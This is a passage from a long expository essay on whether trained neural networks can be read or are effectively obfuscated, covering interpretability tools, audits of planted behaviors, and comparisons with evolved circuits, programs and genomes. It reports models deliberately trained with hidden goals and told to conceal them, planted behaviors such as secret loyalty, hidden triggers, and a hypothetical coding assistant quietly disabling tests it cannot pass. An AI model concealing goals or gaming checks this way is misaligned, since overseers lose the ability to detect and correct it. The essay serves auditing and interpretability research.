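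The method reveals much less about what the behavior is. A flat component could hold a harmful response, a little-known date or random numbers left over from the start of training. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) finds a similar limit in image generators, using curvature with respect to the input instead of the weights. This curvature showed roughly when a model began to memorize its training images, but not how often it copied any particular image.

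### Reading stored facts

Other researchers have tried to interpret memorized knowledge directly. In 2023, Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied how Pythia, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, recalls which sport an athlete plays. They traced the task to five layers with about 50,000 units, using 1,500 athletes. These layers alone gave the right sport for 86 percent of a filtered set of names. But the team could not explain how the layers recalled the sport, and came to doubt that a satisfying explanation exists.

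When people reverse engineer a network, they look for useful intermediate steps, such as a unit that detects edges in a picture. An edge detector is useful because many pictures have edges. The researchers argue that when a network memorizes arbitrary answers, there is no such shared property to use. Knowing LeBron James's team doesn't help anyone work out which team Donovan Mitchell plays for. A unit might output 3 for LeBron James and 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge without representing anything the two have in common. Each unit then acts as a small table of arbitrary numbers, and the network adds the tables together so that the right answer gets the highest total. The researchers conclude that the only complete explanation of such a network is a list of its inputs and outputs.

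Most knowledge is a little less arbitrary than this. A model can form most English plurals by adding an "s" and has to memorize only exceptions such as "children". The team expects the general rule, but not the exceptions, to leave readable traces in the network.

A list of inputs and outputs is a good explanation of memorized facts about athletes, because anyone can run the model on every name. This doesn't work for a hidden trigger, because nobody knows which inputs to list. The 16 secret strings had the same problem.

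Later work on small models is more encouraging. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) first worked out a compact way for a transformer to store several facts about each person, then checked whether training would produce it. In their scheme, the list of numbers that represents a person is roughly the sum of the codes for that person's attributes, such as "London", "physicist" and "English". When the question is about birthplace, a later part of the network selects the code for London and suppresses the others.

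Networks trained by gradient descent developed this structure. The researchers could approximate each person's representation as a sum of attribute codes, and changing the representations had the predicted effects. When they froze the selecting part and gave the people new representations for an entirely different set of facts, the network answered correctly without further training, so the selecting part had learned a general operation and not the facts themselves. After ordinary training, the researchers could read the stored facts, although they knew every person and attribute in advance.

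*MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for building a layer that stores a chosen set of facts. Each fact has a key, such as a representation of France, and a value, such as Paris. When a query arrives, the layer adds up all the values, giving more weight to those whose keys resemble the query. The right value dominates unless the others interfere too much. Layers built this way hold close to the theoretical maximum number of facts. In a small transformer, the researchers could edit facts almost perfectly by replacing the whole layer with a new one, while earlier editing methods scored as low as about 30 percent when changing a tenth of the facts.

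Garcia and colleagues also prove that an existing layer of this type can be rewritten exactly as such a weighted sum. The rewriting starts from a list of inputs, and by the same algebra, almost any sufficiently varied list would work, whether or not the network had memorized the items on it. We therefore can't use the formula to read what a layer has stored or to find an unknown trigger.

### What would put the behavior there?

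The defender's remaining reply is that although a large model has room for millions of hidden behaviors, something in training still has to favor one of them for the model to learn it. Models don't always learn even the facts stated openly in their training data. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with seven times as much junk text. When the networks saw each useful fact only 100 times, they stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. The secret strings were much easier to learn. In the version with random "no" examples, each secret made up one in every 32 training examples.

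This reply is strong against an elaborate behavior unrelated to the training data or rewards. If a reward only distinguishes success from failure, each attempt supplies at most one bit of information. Rewards alone would therefore need at least 100,000 attempts to specify a behavior of 100,000 arbitrary bits, and the rewards would have to favor that behavior consistently.

This argument is weaker against a behavior assembled from existing knowledge. By the same count, a few hundred attempts could supply 200 bits, and that is a tiny part of a large training run. Those attempts would not have to involve the exact situation in which the behavior later causes harm. For example, a coding assistant might earn rewards for quietly disabling tests that it can't pass, and the habit might carry over to security checks that it never encountered in training. Nobody would have intended to hide this behavior,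 but its cause could still be found in the rewards.

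## How much of a trained network has been read

If ordinary training obfuscated whole networks in sense (a), hiding their workings from every efficient method, nobody should be able to read any of them. Several research groups have tried to read networks ranging from one with ten weights to commercial language models. They have read enough to make obfuscation of whole networks very unlikely, but most of what happens inside a large model is still unexplained.

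### Tracing a single answer

The most detailed readings of a large model come from circuit tracing, which Anthropic published in March 2025. A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, probably because the model has to represent more concepts than it has units. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a substitute for the layers that process each word separately. The substitute has far more units, called features, and its training penalizes having many active at once, so a feature often corresponds to one recognizable thing. The researchers then drew a graph of how the active features influenced each other and the model's next word. They tested the graph by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

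Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models, using a substitute with 30 million features. Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin", so the model was not relying only on a memorized answer. A direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin also operated. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

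This is strong evidence against obfuscation of the whole network. A program that first identifies the state as Texas and one that looks up each city in a table could give identical answers, and an obfuscator is supposed to hide which one it was given. In the known constructions, the intermediate values also look random, so swapping some of them would almost certainly produce nonsense instead of the capital of California.

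However, Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them "satisfying insight" for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose successful cases to present, and they write that even in these they explained only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### What the graphs leave out

One strict test runs the substitute in place of the original layers and checks whether the most likely next word stays the same. In an 18-layer research model, the largest substitute agreed with the original on 50 percent of prompts, excluding words that were easy for the model to predict. A more lenient test compares the activations, the numbers that pass through the network. By a standard measure, the substitute's error was about 11.5 percent in the research model and 21.7 percent in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

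To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the missing activity back as "error nodes", which influence the rest of the graph but have no explanation. In one graph they present as representative, 61 percent of the influence on the output came from the prompt through features, and the rest from error nodes. In some cases, everything of interest is in the error nodes. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused when someone used scrambled capital letters to ask for malware, but the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

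The graphs also did not explain the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words it draws information from. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph attributes this prediction to the earlier "Sally" without explaining why the model attended to that word. Anthropic's researchers added attention to the graphs in July 2025, but their post on the Transformer Circuits Thread lists many open questions. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of networks, now offers a similar extension by the group OpenMOSS for an open model with 1.7 billion parameters.

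These failures have ordinary causes, and some have shrunk as the tools improved. Adding features reduced errors, though with diminishing gains. In the representative example, the newer design traced 61 percent of the influence, compared with 37 percent for an older design that used a separate substitute for each layer. One would expect this if the networks were obfuscated only in sense (c), meaning that present methods cannot read them.

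*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that translates activations into English. One copy of a model learns to describe a list of activations in a few short paragraphs, and another copy learns to reconstruct the activations from that text. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. The descriptions captured 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

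The descriptions also contain false statements, such as a reference to a historical source that the text never mentioned. The researchers therefore look for recurring themes and check them in other ways. In one test, a description suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted the edited description back into activations and used the difference to adjust the model. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

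The method has also helped explain behavior that nobody planted. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The descriptions suggested that the model had assumed the user was a native speaker of that language, often on weak evidence. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

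Only a small part of a network's activity may be easy to describe in words. A July 2026 paper found that Claude has a small set of representations it can report on and reason with, on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing, according to a summary in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automatic relay of Anthropic's announcements.

### Looking for a planted goal

Audits test whether reading a network can reveal something its developers would want to know. Anthropic built a model with a hidden goal for this purpose. Researchers first trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about an invented study of 52 biases in reward models, which automatically score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. For example, the model put chocolate in recipes and added unrequested verses to poems.

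Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these biases that was active in all 100 short conversations they tested, but in only one of 100 when they removed the conversation format from the same text. Suppressing this and related features cut the probability of an unrequested verse from about 48 percent to 12 percent. But the researchers already knew what the goal was.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a harder test, in which an AI auditor had to discover the goal. With the English descriptions, the auditor succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts, even without access to the training data. Without the descriptions, it succeeded in less than 3 percent, even when it had other tools for inspecting the model's internals. The success rate is low, but the difference matters because access to the internals of a fully obfuscated model should give an auditor almost no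 advantage. The result also depended on which layer the researchers examined. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that descriptions of a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific biases but not the reward models behind them.

Internal tools did less well in a broader comparison. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 kinds of behavior, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, in 56 models and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its behavior. The table shows how often at least one guess was right.

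| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many samples of what the model expects a user to write | 53.2% |
| Many replies with the opening words already supplied | 51.6% |
| Changes to activations meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

Only the last of these additions works on the model's internals, and it made the investigator perform worse. On the group of models where internal tools helped most, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average. Sparse autoencoders, which separate activations into features much as circuit tracing does, helped little on any group.

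This result is discouraging for the tools, but it is weaker evidence about the weights. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator often used a tool too little, or had useful evidence and drew no conclusion from it. Another approach may do better on the same kind of model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that retrains a model while limiting which parameters can change. Seven of 13 AuditBench models passed a preregistered check that they clearly showed the planted behavior, and the method worked on all seven.

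### A network of 432 weights

Small networks allow a much stricter test. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks. ARC has spent the longest on networks that take a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second-largest.

| Weights | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | How well ARC understands it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Fully |
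| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less fully |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partly |

ARC wants a mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy, meaning one derived from the weights, as in its work on random networks. To decide whether an explanation is complete, ARC adds up the coincidences that the explanation relies on or leaves unexplained. A coincidence with a probability of one half counts as one bit, and one with a probability of a quarter counts as two. The explanation of the smallest network totals about 40 bits, with 14 for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 for comparisons between pairs of numbers, and 22 for two pairs that agree to within about 1 part in 2,048. ARC considers this a full understanding because training plausibly had to do about 40 bits of selection to find such a network.

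The network with 432 weights has 16 internal units, and ARC worked out what five of them do. Two of the units together keep track of the largest number so far. At each step, the first unit takes the sum of the two units' previous values. The second takes the new number minus that sum, or zero if the result is negative. For the inputs 3, 5 and 2, this gives:

| Input | First unit | Second unit | Sum |
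|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The other three units compute similar maximums, in two cases leaving out one of the recent numbers. ARC extended this idea to build a 22-unit network by hand that is 99 percent accurate. But most of the trained network's other 11 units have many strong connections, and ARC could not match them to units in the handmade version. The small errors in ARC's approximate descriptions also mattered more for the more complex units. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as by sampling.

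Finding the two units that track the maximum would count as a success by the standard of circuit tracing. ARC's result is therefore compatible with Anthropic's, and suggests that even a good partial reading of a network can be far from complete.

The 432-weight network is also evidence that a network can be hard to understand without containing anything like a cryptographer's construction, so unreadable weights are not by themselves a sign of cryptography. At 32 bits each, its weights take up less than 2 kilobytes, a tiny fraction of the space that cryptographers' obfuscated programs have needed. Readers who took up ARC's challenge soon described more of the network, although they relied partly on observing its behavior and not only on its weights.

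### Networks made mostly of zeros

The handmade network shows that the task can be done in a more readable way. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tested whether gradient descent can find readable implementations when a network has few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

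They then chose 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest part of the network that could do each one. These parts were about 16 times smaller in the sparse network than in an ordinary network that predicted text equally well.

One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One unit responds to any opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the text, an attention step uses the first unit to locate the opening mark and copies the second unit's value. The mechanism uses only nine connections. Its main components have 41 in total, so this explanation doesn't cover everything they might do.

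In another task, the sparse model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. It measures nesting depth by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text. The researchers realized that a long list would dilute this average, and they confirmed that long lists made the model use too few brackets. Ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistake, so what researchers learn from a sparse network may carry over to ordinary ones.

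Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. They have not managed to keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even in small models, explaining one mechanism took a researcher about a day.

Ordinary training does not seem to select for readability. Some tasks have readable implementations, and gradient descent can reach them when most weights have to be zero, but without that restriction it reaches implementations that are much more spread out. This is probably because an ordinary network can use the same weight for many purposes, which improves its predictions but makes each purpose harder to isolate. Training therefore mildly discourages readability, though it does not reward concealment.

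The 16-fold difference may exaggerate the problem, because it counts raw units and connections, and an ordinary network might look simpler if researchers described it in terms of features. But the contrast remains at the level of single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a large fraction of the weights in sparse networks have individual explanations, counting the zeros as trivially explained, but that this is not true of ordinary networks.

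### The part that nobody has read

Researchers have read the parts of networks that their methods reach most easily, so their successes are a biased sample. The planted goal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, had a feature that was active in every conversation tested. A behavior that occurs only after a rare trigger might have no feature in the substitute model, because that model learns its features from ordinary text in which the trigger never appears.

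Better average coverage would not solve this. If a trigger occurs in one text out of a billion, missing everything the model did on that text would raise the substitute's average error by only about a billionth, too little to notice next to an error of 21.7 percent. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a substitute with no error on its training text could still behave differently from the model on unusual inputs.

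Rare behavior may also depend on parts of the network that contribute little to ordinary answers. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest part of a language model that could approximate its output. They found that a small part, mostly from the early layers, could reproduce the model's most likely next words. Someone who had explained only that part could predict most of what the model writes and still know little about its less likely outputs. The unexplained part can matter a great deal, as the networks with 16 secret strings show.

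Reading a network reveals little about sense (b), because even a complete reading does not necessarily make a computation easier to invert. The mechanisms researchers have traced in language models so far, such as looking up a capital or matching a quotation mark, do not look like ciphers. But a cipher that affected only rare outputs would probably not appear in the graphs.

Gao and colleagues raise a more pessimistic possibility, that capable models perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". If so, a reader would need another way to put an upper limit on what the unexplained part of a network could do. Gross and colleagues found that limits that require little computation can be far too high to be useful, even for very small networks.

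## What other blind searches produce

Like gradient descent, biological evolution improves designs step by step without anyone planning the result. Evolutionary algorithms imitate evolution on a computer by making random changes to a group of candidate designs, scoring each one and breeding the next group from the best. Scientists have spent decades analyzing how the resulting designs work, and their findings offer some evidence about whether unplanned designs tend to be unreadable. Two earlier cases suggest the answer varies. The superoptimizer's programs were short but convoluted, while the networks that people bred on Picbreeder were tidier than their trained copies.

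### A circuit that depends on its chip

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) evolved an electronic circuit to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The circuit used a corner of 10 by 10 cells on a reconfigurable chip, whose connections a computer can change by writing bits to memory. Each cell can compute a simple logical function of the signals from its four neighbors, and 1,800 bits specify all the functions and connections. Thompson provided no clock, which an engineer would normally use to time the tones. The cells respond in under 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the lower tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long.

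The algorithm started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. It loaded each string onto the chip, played ten half-second tones and measured how much the average output voltage differed between the two frequencies. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and made the other 49 by mixing earlier strings and flipping an average of 2.7 bits in each. The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts for both tones. After about 4,100 generations, the output was steadily high for one tone and steadily low for the other.

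In earlier attempts, Thompson checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, and those attempts failed. Evolution succeeded once he changed the scoring so that every small improvement raised the score. This supports the defender's point that a blind search rarely builds something that is useless until it is complete.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson froze cells at a constant value one after another and left each one frozen if the circuit still worked. Only 32 cells had to stay active. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output. Freezing one of them badly disrupted the circuit, even though none of its neighbors took its result as an input. Thompson suspected that such cells influenced their neighbors in ways the wiring diagram didn't show, through the power supply or electromagnetic fields.

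The circuit also depended on its surroundings. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10 °C that the chip had been exposed to during the experiment. Its output began to flicker when Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. Moving the circuit to another part of the same chip lowered its score by about 7 percent, although another 100 generations of evolution restored its performance. It did worse on a second chip of the same model, too.

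Analysts later explained much of the circuit. Its loops stop oscillating within 20 nanoseconds of the input voltage going high and remain still until it drops. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the drop, the output correctly reflects how long the voltage was high. The analysts worked out how the circuit turns a slight difference in its first oscillations into a steady answer. The unconnected cells lie next to wires whose timing is critical and seem to fine-tune the delays. But the analysts could not identify what records the length of the pulse while everything is still. Their best guess was that charge slowly builds up or drains away somewhere in the chip. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the effect.

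Even this partial explanation let the analysts address a practical worry about such a strange circuit, that it might work for months and then misbehave. They could conclude that this was very unlikely because each pulse returns the loops to the same fixed state. The part they could not explain was a physical property of the chip rather than intricate logic.

### Programs that fill up with inert code

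Genetic programming evolves computer programs, usually represented as trees whose nodes are inputs and operations. Two parents produce a child by exchanging branches, so programs can grow or shrink. In practice they often grow far beyond what the task needs, which researchers call bloat. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018) quotes a standard definition of bloat as growth "without (significant) return in terms of fitness", where fitness is the score that determines which programs reproduce.

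In *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, Langdon (2017) let tree-shaped programs evolve for up to 100,000 generations. The programs had to compute a simple function of six on-off inputs, in which two inputs select which of the other four to output. In the main runs, the trees grew until they reached a limit of a million nodes, and some in the longest runs exceeded 100 million. Yet in the first run, an average of only 497 nodes affected the output. A person can write the same function as a tree of 27 nodes, so even the working part was about 18 times as large as necessary.

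The rest of the tree is inert for simple reasons. The expression "*x* and not *x*" is always false, so "(*x* and not *x*) and *B*" is false whatever *B* is. *B* can be a branch with half a million nodes, and evolution can rearrange it in any way without changing the output.

One of several proposed explanations for bloat is that inert code protects a program. Exchanging branches usually does more harm than good, but in a mostly inert program the change will probably fall in code that has no effect. This protection can be strong. Langdon found that over 500 generations of a typical run, 99.6 percent of children differed from their parent only in code beneath a part that always gave the same value. Only about one in 260 of these children scored worse than their parent, compared with about 40 percent of the few children with changes elsewhere.

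Langdon and Poli's *Fitness Causes Bloat* explains bloat without relying on protection. A given solution generally has many more long versions than short ones, so once a search stops finding better programs, it mostly finds new versions of the programs it already has, and most of those are long. The same kind of counting argument applied to the spare gates in reversible circuits. *The Evolution of Size and Shape* tested the protection theory, found it incomplete and concluded that bloat is inherent in any search that can vary a program's length and has no bias against long programs. Soule and Heckendorn's *An Analysis of the Causes of Code Growth in Genetic Programming* (2002) lists a third candidate, "removal bias". Removing a branch is harmless only if the whole branch is inert, which limits its size, but its replacement can be much larger.

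Soule, Foster and Dickinson (1996), in *Code Growth in Genetic Programming*, tried deleting the inert code, and the programs filled up instead with code that could have had an effect but never ran. A penalty on length did limit their size. But *Effects of Code Growth and Parsimony Pressure* (1998) reports that such penalties often lower average performance, because some populations fail completely while others do well. *Destructiveness of Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure and Alleviation by a Concatenation Crossover* (2018) explains one way that favoring short programs can keep a search from finding better ones. In its example, a program improves only after several additions, none of which helps on its own. A rule that prefers the shorter of two equally good programs tends to remove the first additions before the last one arrives.

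A computer can often find the working part of a bloated program that looks impenetrable. *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming* (Banzhaf and Bakurov, 2024) describes a method that calculates what every branch outputs on the training data and replaces large branches with the smallest ones that give the same results. For example, "*x* + *x* + *x*" in one part of a tree can be replaced by "3 × *x*" from another. On five prediction tasks, this made programs two to three times shorter. Allowing replacements that gave only similar results made them 10 to 20 times shorter, but the best programs then became less accurate.

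Like the procedure DeMoss and colleagues used to strip noise from networks, this method can discard a special response to an input that wasn't in the training data. Langdon's function has only 64 possible inputs, so anyone can rule that out by trying them all.

### A bacterium with 473 genes

A bacterial genome is the product of a much longer blind search. *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome* (Hutchison, Chuang et al., 2016) describes how researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute tried to shrink one until they could explain every remaining gene. They started with a synthetic copy of the 901-gene genome of *Mycoplasma mycoides* and inserted pieces of DNA at random places to learn which genes the cell could do without.

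Their first design relied on a limited set of these insertions and on what biologists already knew. They tested it in eight segments, and only one produced living cells, which grew poorly. The design had left out many genes that a cell can survive without but needs to grow well. After three more rounds, the researchers had a living cell, JCVI-syn3.0, with 473 genes. Its genome is smaller than that of any known natural cell that can reproduce by itself.

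They could not say exactly what 149 of those genes did. For some, they knew roughly what kind of protein the gene produces but not what that protein does in the cell. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* notes that researchers could not assign 79 of the 149 even to a broad category.

Biologists have since reduced the number of unexplained genes. Danchin and Fang (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, proposed roles for a significant number of them by looking for missing functions as an engineer would. They attribute part of the difficulty to kludges, which arise because evolution builds new functions from existing structures. Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*, started with 56 proteins that still had no informative description and found resemblances to known proteins for 16 of them. About 40 still have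 no good lead, and biologists know the roles of some other proteins only in general terms. The new matches come from computer comparisons of sequences and predicted shapes, so they still need experimental tests.

Several of the matched proteins resemble bacterial toxins, antitoxins or defenses against viruses, which a cell in a clean laboratory dish should not need. Some lack the chemical groups they would need to work as enzymes. Mushegian and colleagues suggest that a few of these genes may matter only because disrupting them disturbs the genes next to them. They would then be like the unconnected cells in Thompson's circuit, whose position mattered more than their function. But at least two of the genes must produce something that the cell needs for an unknown reason.

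The minimal cell is compact, yet it remains hard to read even with most of the spare material gone. This makes it less likely that a preference for small implementations would be enough to make networks readable. But the number of unexplained genes has fallen steadily as methods improved, as one would expect of obfuscation in sense (c), where only present methods fail.

### Dependence without benefit

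Genomes may also contain complexity that never gave an organism any advantage. Biologists call the process constructive neutral evolution. *Domestication of self-splicing introns during eukaryogenesis* explains it with two molecules, A and B:

1. A does its job alone.
2. B happens to bind to A, without affecting the job.
3. A mutation occurs that would normally damage A, but B's presence compensates for it. The mutation does no harm, so it can spread by chance.
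4. A can no longer work without B.

Only reversing that particular mutation would restore A's independence, while many other mutations could increase the dependence or create new dependences elsewhere. Complexity therefore tends to ratchet upward, as *The Constructive Neutral Evolution of Behaviour* explains. *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology* emphasizes that the organism ends up with an extra necessary part but is no fitter than before. *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later* lists some of biologists' names for the results, including "irremediable complexity" and "biological Rube Goldberg machines".

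In 2012, Gregory Finnigan and colleagues demonstrated a similar process in a ring of proteins that helps cells pump protons. Most complex organisms build the ring from two kinds of protein, but fungi need three. The researchers reconstructed the protein that one of the genes encoded before it was duplicated, and found that it could replace both of its modern descendants in yeast. Each descendant had lost the ability to sit beside certain neighbors in the ring, so the cell now needed both, which made the ring more complicated.

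Gradient descent might create similar dependencies. If one unit happens to cancel another's errors, correcting those errors would do little to reduce the loss. Someone who studied either unit alone would then misunderstand it. But patient experiments can work out such dependencies, as they did for the fungal ring, even though they formed hundreds of millions of years ago.

### Simple shapes from random mutations

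The best biological evidence for the simplicity argument comes from *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022). Chico Camargo and Ard Louis worked on both this paper and the 2018 study that drew 100 million random networks. The team simulated the evolution of shapes made from self-assembling square tiles. Each genome lists up to 16 kinds of tile and specifies which edges stick together.

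In one set of simulations of evolution, every shape made of 16 tiles had the same, maximum fitness. Only 17 of the 13,079,255 such shapes belong to the two most symmetric classes, but those 17 made up about 30 percent of the shapes that took over the population. That is over 200,000 times their share of all possible shapes. Selection could not explain this, because all the shapes were equally fit. The cause was that random mutation produced symmetric shapes far more often. A symmetric shape can be built from a few kinds of tile used repeatedly, so most of its genome is free to vary and many different genomes produce it.

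Johnston and colleagues found the same pattern in nature. Among 34,287 known protein complexes, simple and symmetric arrangements were much more common than complicated ones. RNA molecules also folded into simple structures more often. In a model of the yeast cell cycle with 156 parameters, the natural behavior was the simplest the researchers found and the most likely to arise from random parameter settings. The frequencies obey the same kind of bound as those of functions in random neural networks.

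The researchers expect the bias to be weaker for traits that depend on many genes. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports the bias in Richard Dawkins's "biomorphs", a computer model of how bodies develop, but adds that evidence from real development will be harder to get.

These results strengthen the first premise, because they show a preference for simple outcomes in a search that uses no gradients. But they concern what a genome produces, not how readable the genome is. Simple outcomes are common because they leave much of the genome unconstrained, and the unconstrained part can contain anything. Similarly, Langdon's programs compute a simple function with a tree of a million nodes. The process that makes simple functions likely can therefore also make their implementations cluttered.

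Clutter is easier to deal with in a design made of separate modules, which evolution sometimes produces. In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved logic circuits with four inputs, *x*, *y*, *z* and *w*. One goal was to detect whether both *x* differs from *y* and *z* differs from *w*, and another was to detect whether at least one of these pairs differs. With a single fixed goal, the circuits usually became tangled. When the goal switched every few generations, they developed a separate module for each pair, because the same modules were useful for both goals.

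In 2013, Jeff Clune and colleagues got modular networks even with a fixed goal by slightly penalizing each connection. This fits what Gao and colleagues found when they forced most of a language model's weights to be zero. *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution* (Hernández-Orozco, Kiani and Zenil, 2018) reports that mutations biased toward simplicity could also produce modules in simulations, by preserving useful structures once they appeared. Thompson's circuit evolved without such pressure, and he was not surprised that it lacked modules. Modularity seems to depend on the conditions of the search, so developers should not assume that a network will be modular, though they could encourage it.

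### Where the comparison with gradient descent fails

Nobody has shown that any of these unplanned products is cryptographically hard to analyze. In 2006, Julio Hernández-Castro and colleagues used genetic programming to evolve a cipher, but they scored programs on how thoroughly each one scrambled its inputs. This rewarded partial scrambling, which ordinary tasks rarely do.

The lack of known accidental ciphers is only moderate evidence, because we might not recognize one. A computation that is infeasible to analyze could look much like one that nobody has understood yet, such as the function of one of the 40 unexplained genes. But biologists have no particular reason to suspect ciphers in those genes, and they have often solved similar puzzles.

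Gradient descent's products could also be harder to read than evolution's. Evolution usually tests a few changes at a time, whereas gradient descent adjusts all the weights together, so it can spread one function over millions of weights that each contribute very little. Thompson saw a small version of this problem when freezing any one of several cells in a corner of the circuit did too little harm for the automatic test to detect, but freezing them all did noticeable damage. In a large network, testing weights one at a time could miss most of the weights that matter.

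Some designs are also harder to reach by gradient descent than by evolution. A single mutation can rewire a circuit completely, and harmless mutations can accumulate until one more makes them useful. Gradient descent has fewer chances to reach a design when the small steps toward it bring no improvement, so it is even less likely than evolution to produce a working cipher by accident.

Redundancy also takes a different form in networks. A network has a fixed size, so it cannot bloat by growing longer. Its spare capacity lies mostly in combinations of weights that don't affect the output, and these may not be separate parts that can be deleted like a useless branch of a program.

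The most important advantage for anyone analyzing a network is exact access, which lets them read every weight and intermediate value, repeat a run, and change any number without disturbing the rest. The analysts of Thompson's circuit could not see every voltage inside the chip, and their measurements sometimes stopped it from working. Biologists have to infer what a protein does from slow, indirect experiments. A network's mathematics has no unmeasured charge that could store information between steps, so the mystery that remained in Thompson's circuit does not arise there.

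This advantage has to compensate for a large difference in scale, since Thompson's circuit had 32 working cells and a large model has billions of weights. The circuit's analysts could also study its ancestors. They compared the first one that responded to the pitch of a tone with its immediate predecessor, which did not. The two had identical logic diagrams, which helped rule out one theory of how the circuit worked.

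## Can the record of training explain the result?

Another defense against obfuscated networks doesn't rely on simplicity. Training builds a network's structure in small steps that someone can watch, so a second program could update an explanation of the network after every step. If each step adds only a little that needs explaining, the program could keep the explanation current however tangled the weights became, and nobody would have to decipher the finished network from scratch.

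### Searching for an explanation alongside the model

Paul Christiano's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (ARC, 2022) sets out this argument. Christiano assumes that researchers will find a formal definition of an explanation that lets a computer score any proposed one. As a first attempt, he also assumes that an explanation is no larger than the model it explains. A model with 175 billion parameters might then have an explanation with as many parameters. No person could understand it, but the kind of automatic search that found the model might also find the explanation.

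The simplest case is a search that tries candidates at random. A model that takes 20 bits to specify is one of about a million candidates, and so is a 20-bit explanation. Finding both takes about twice as long as finding the model alone.

Watching training helps an explainer because local search improves a model gradually. Suppose each step tries 1,024 random changes and keeps the best one. Picking one of 1,024 changes takes 10 bits, so 10,000 steps try about 10 million changes and add up to 100,000 bits of structure. An explainer that already has a good explanation of the current model only has to find the right small change to it. If that change also takes at most 10 bits, the explainer tries another 10 million changes over the whole of training, doubling the total. An explainer that saw only the finished model and guessed at random might have to search through 2^100,000 candidates.

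Gradient descent doesn't try out candidates, so this way of counting doesn't apply to it. Christiano thought it "very plausible" that an argument that worked for local search would extend to gradient descent. The explainer would presumably follow the slope of the explanation's score, as training follows the slope of the loss. But an improvement to the explanation might have several parts that help only in combination. The explainer would then have no slope to follow, just as gradient descent has none when half a cipher doesn't reduce the loss.

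### Gliders in the Game of Life

Christiano rejected the assumption about size because the Game of Life is a counterexample. The game is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes in steps. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells are dead in the next step.

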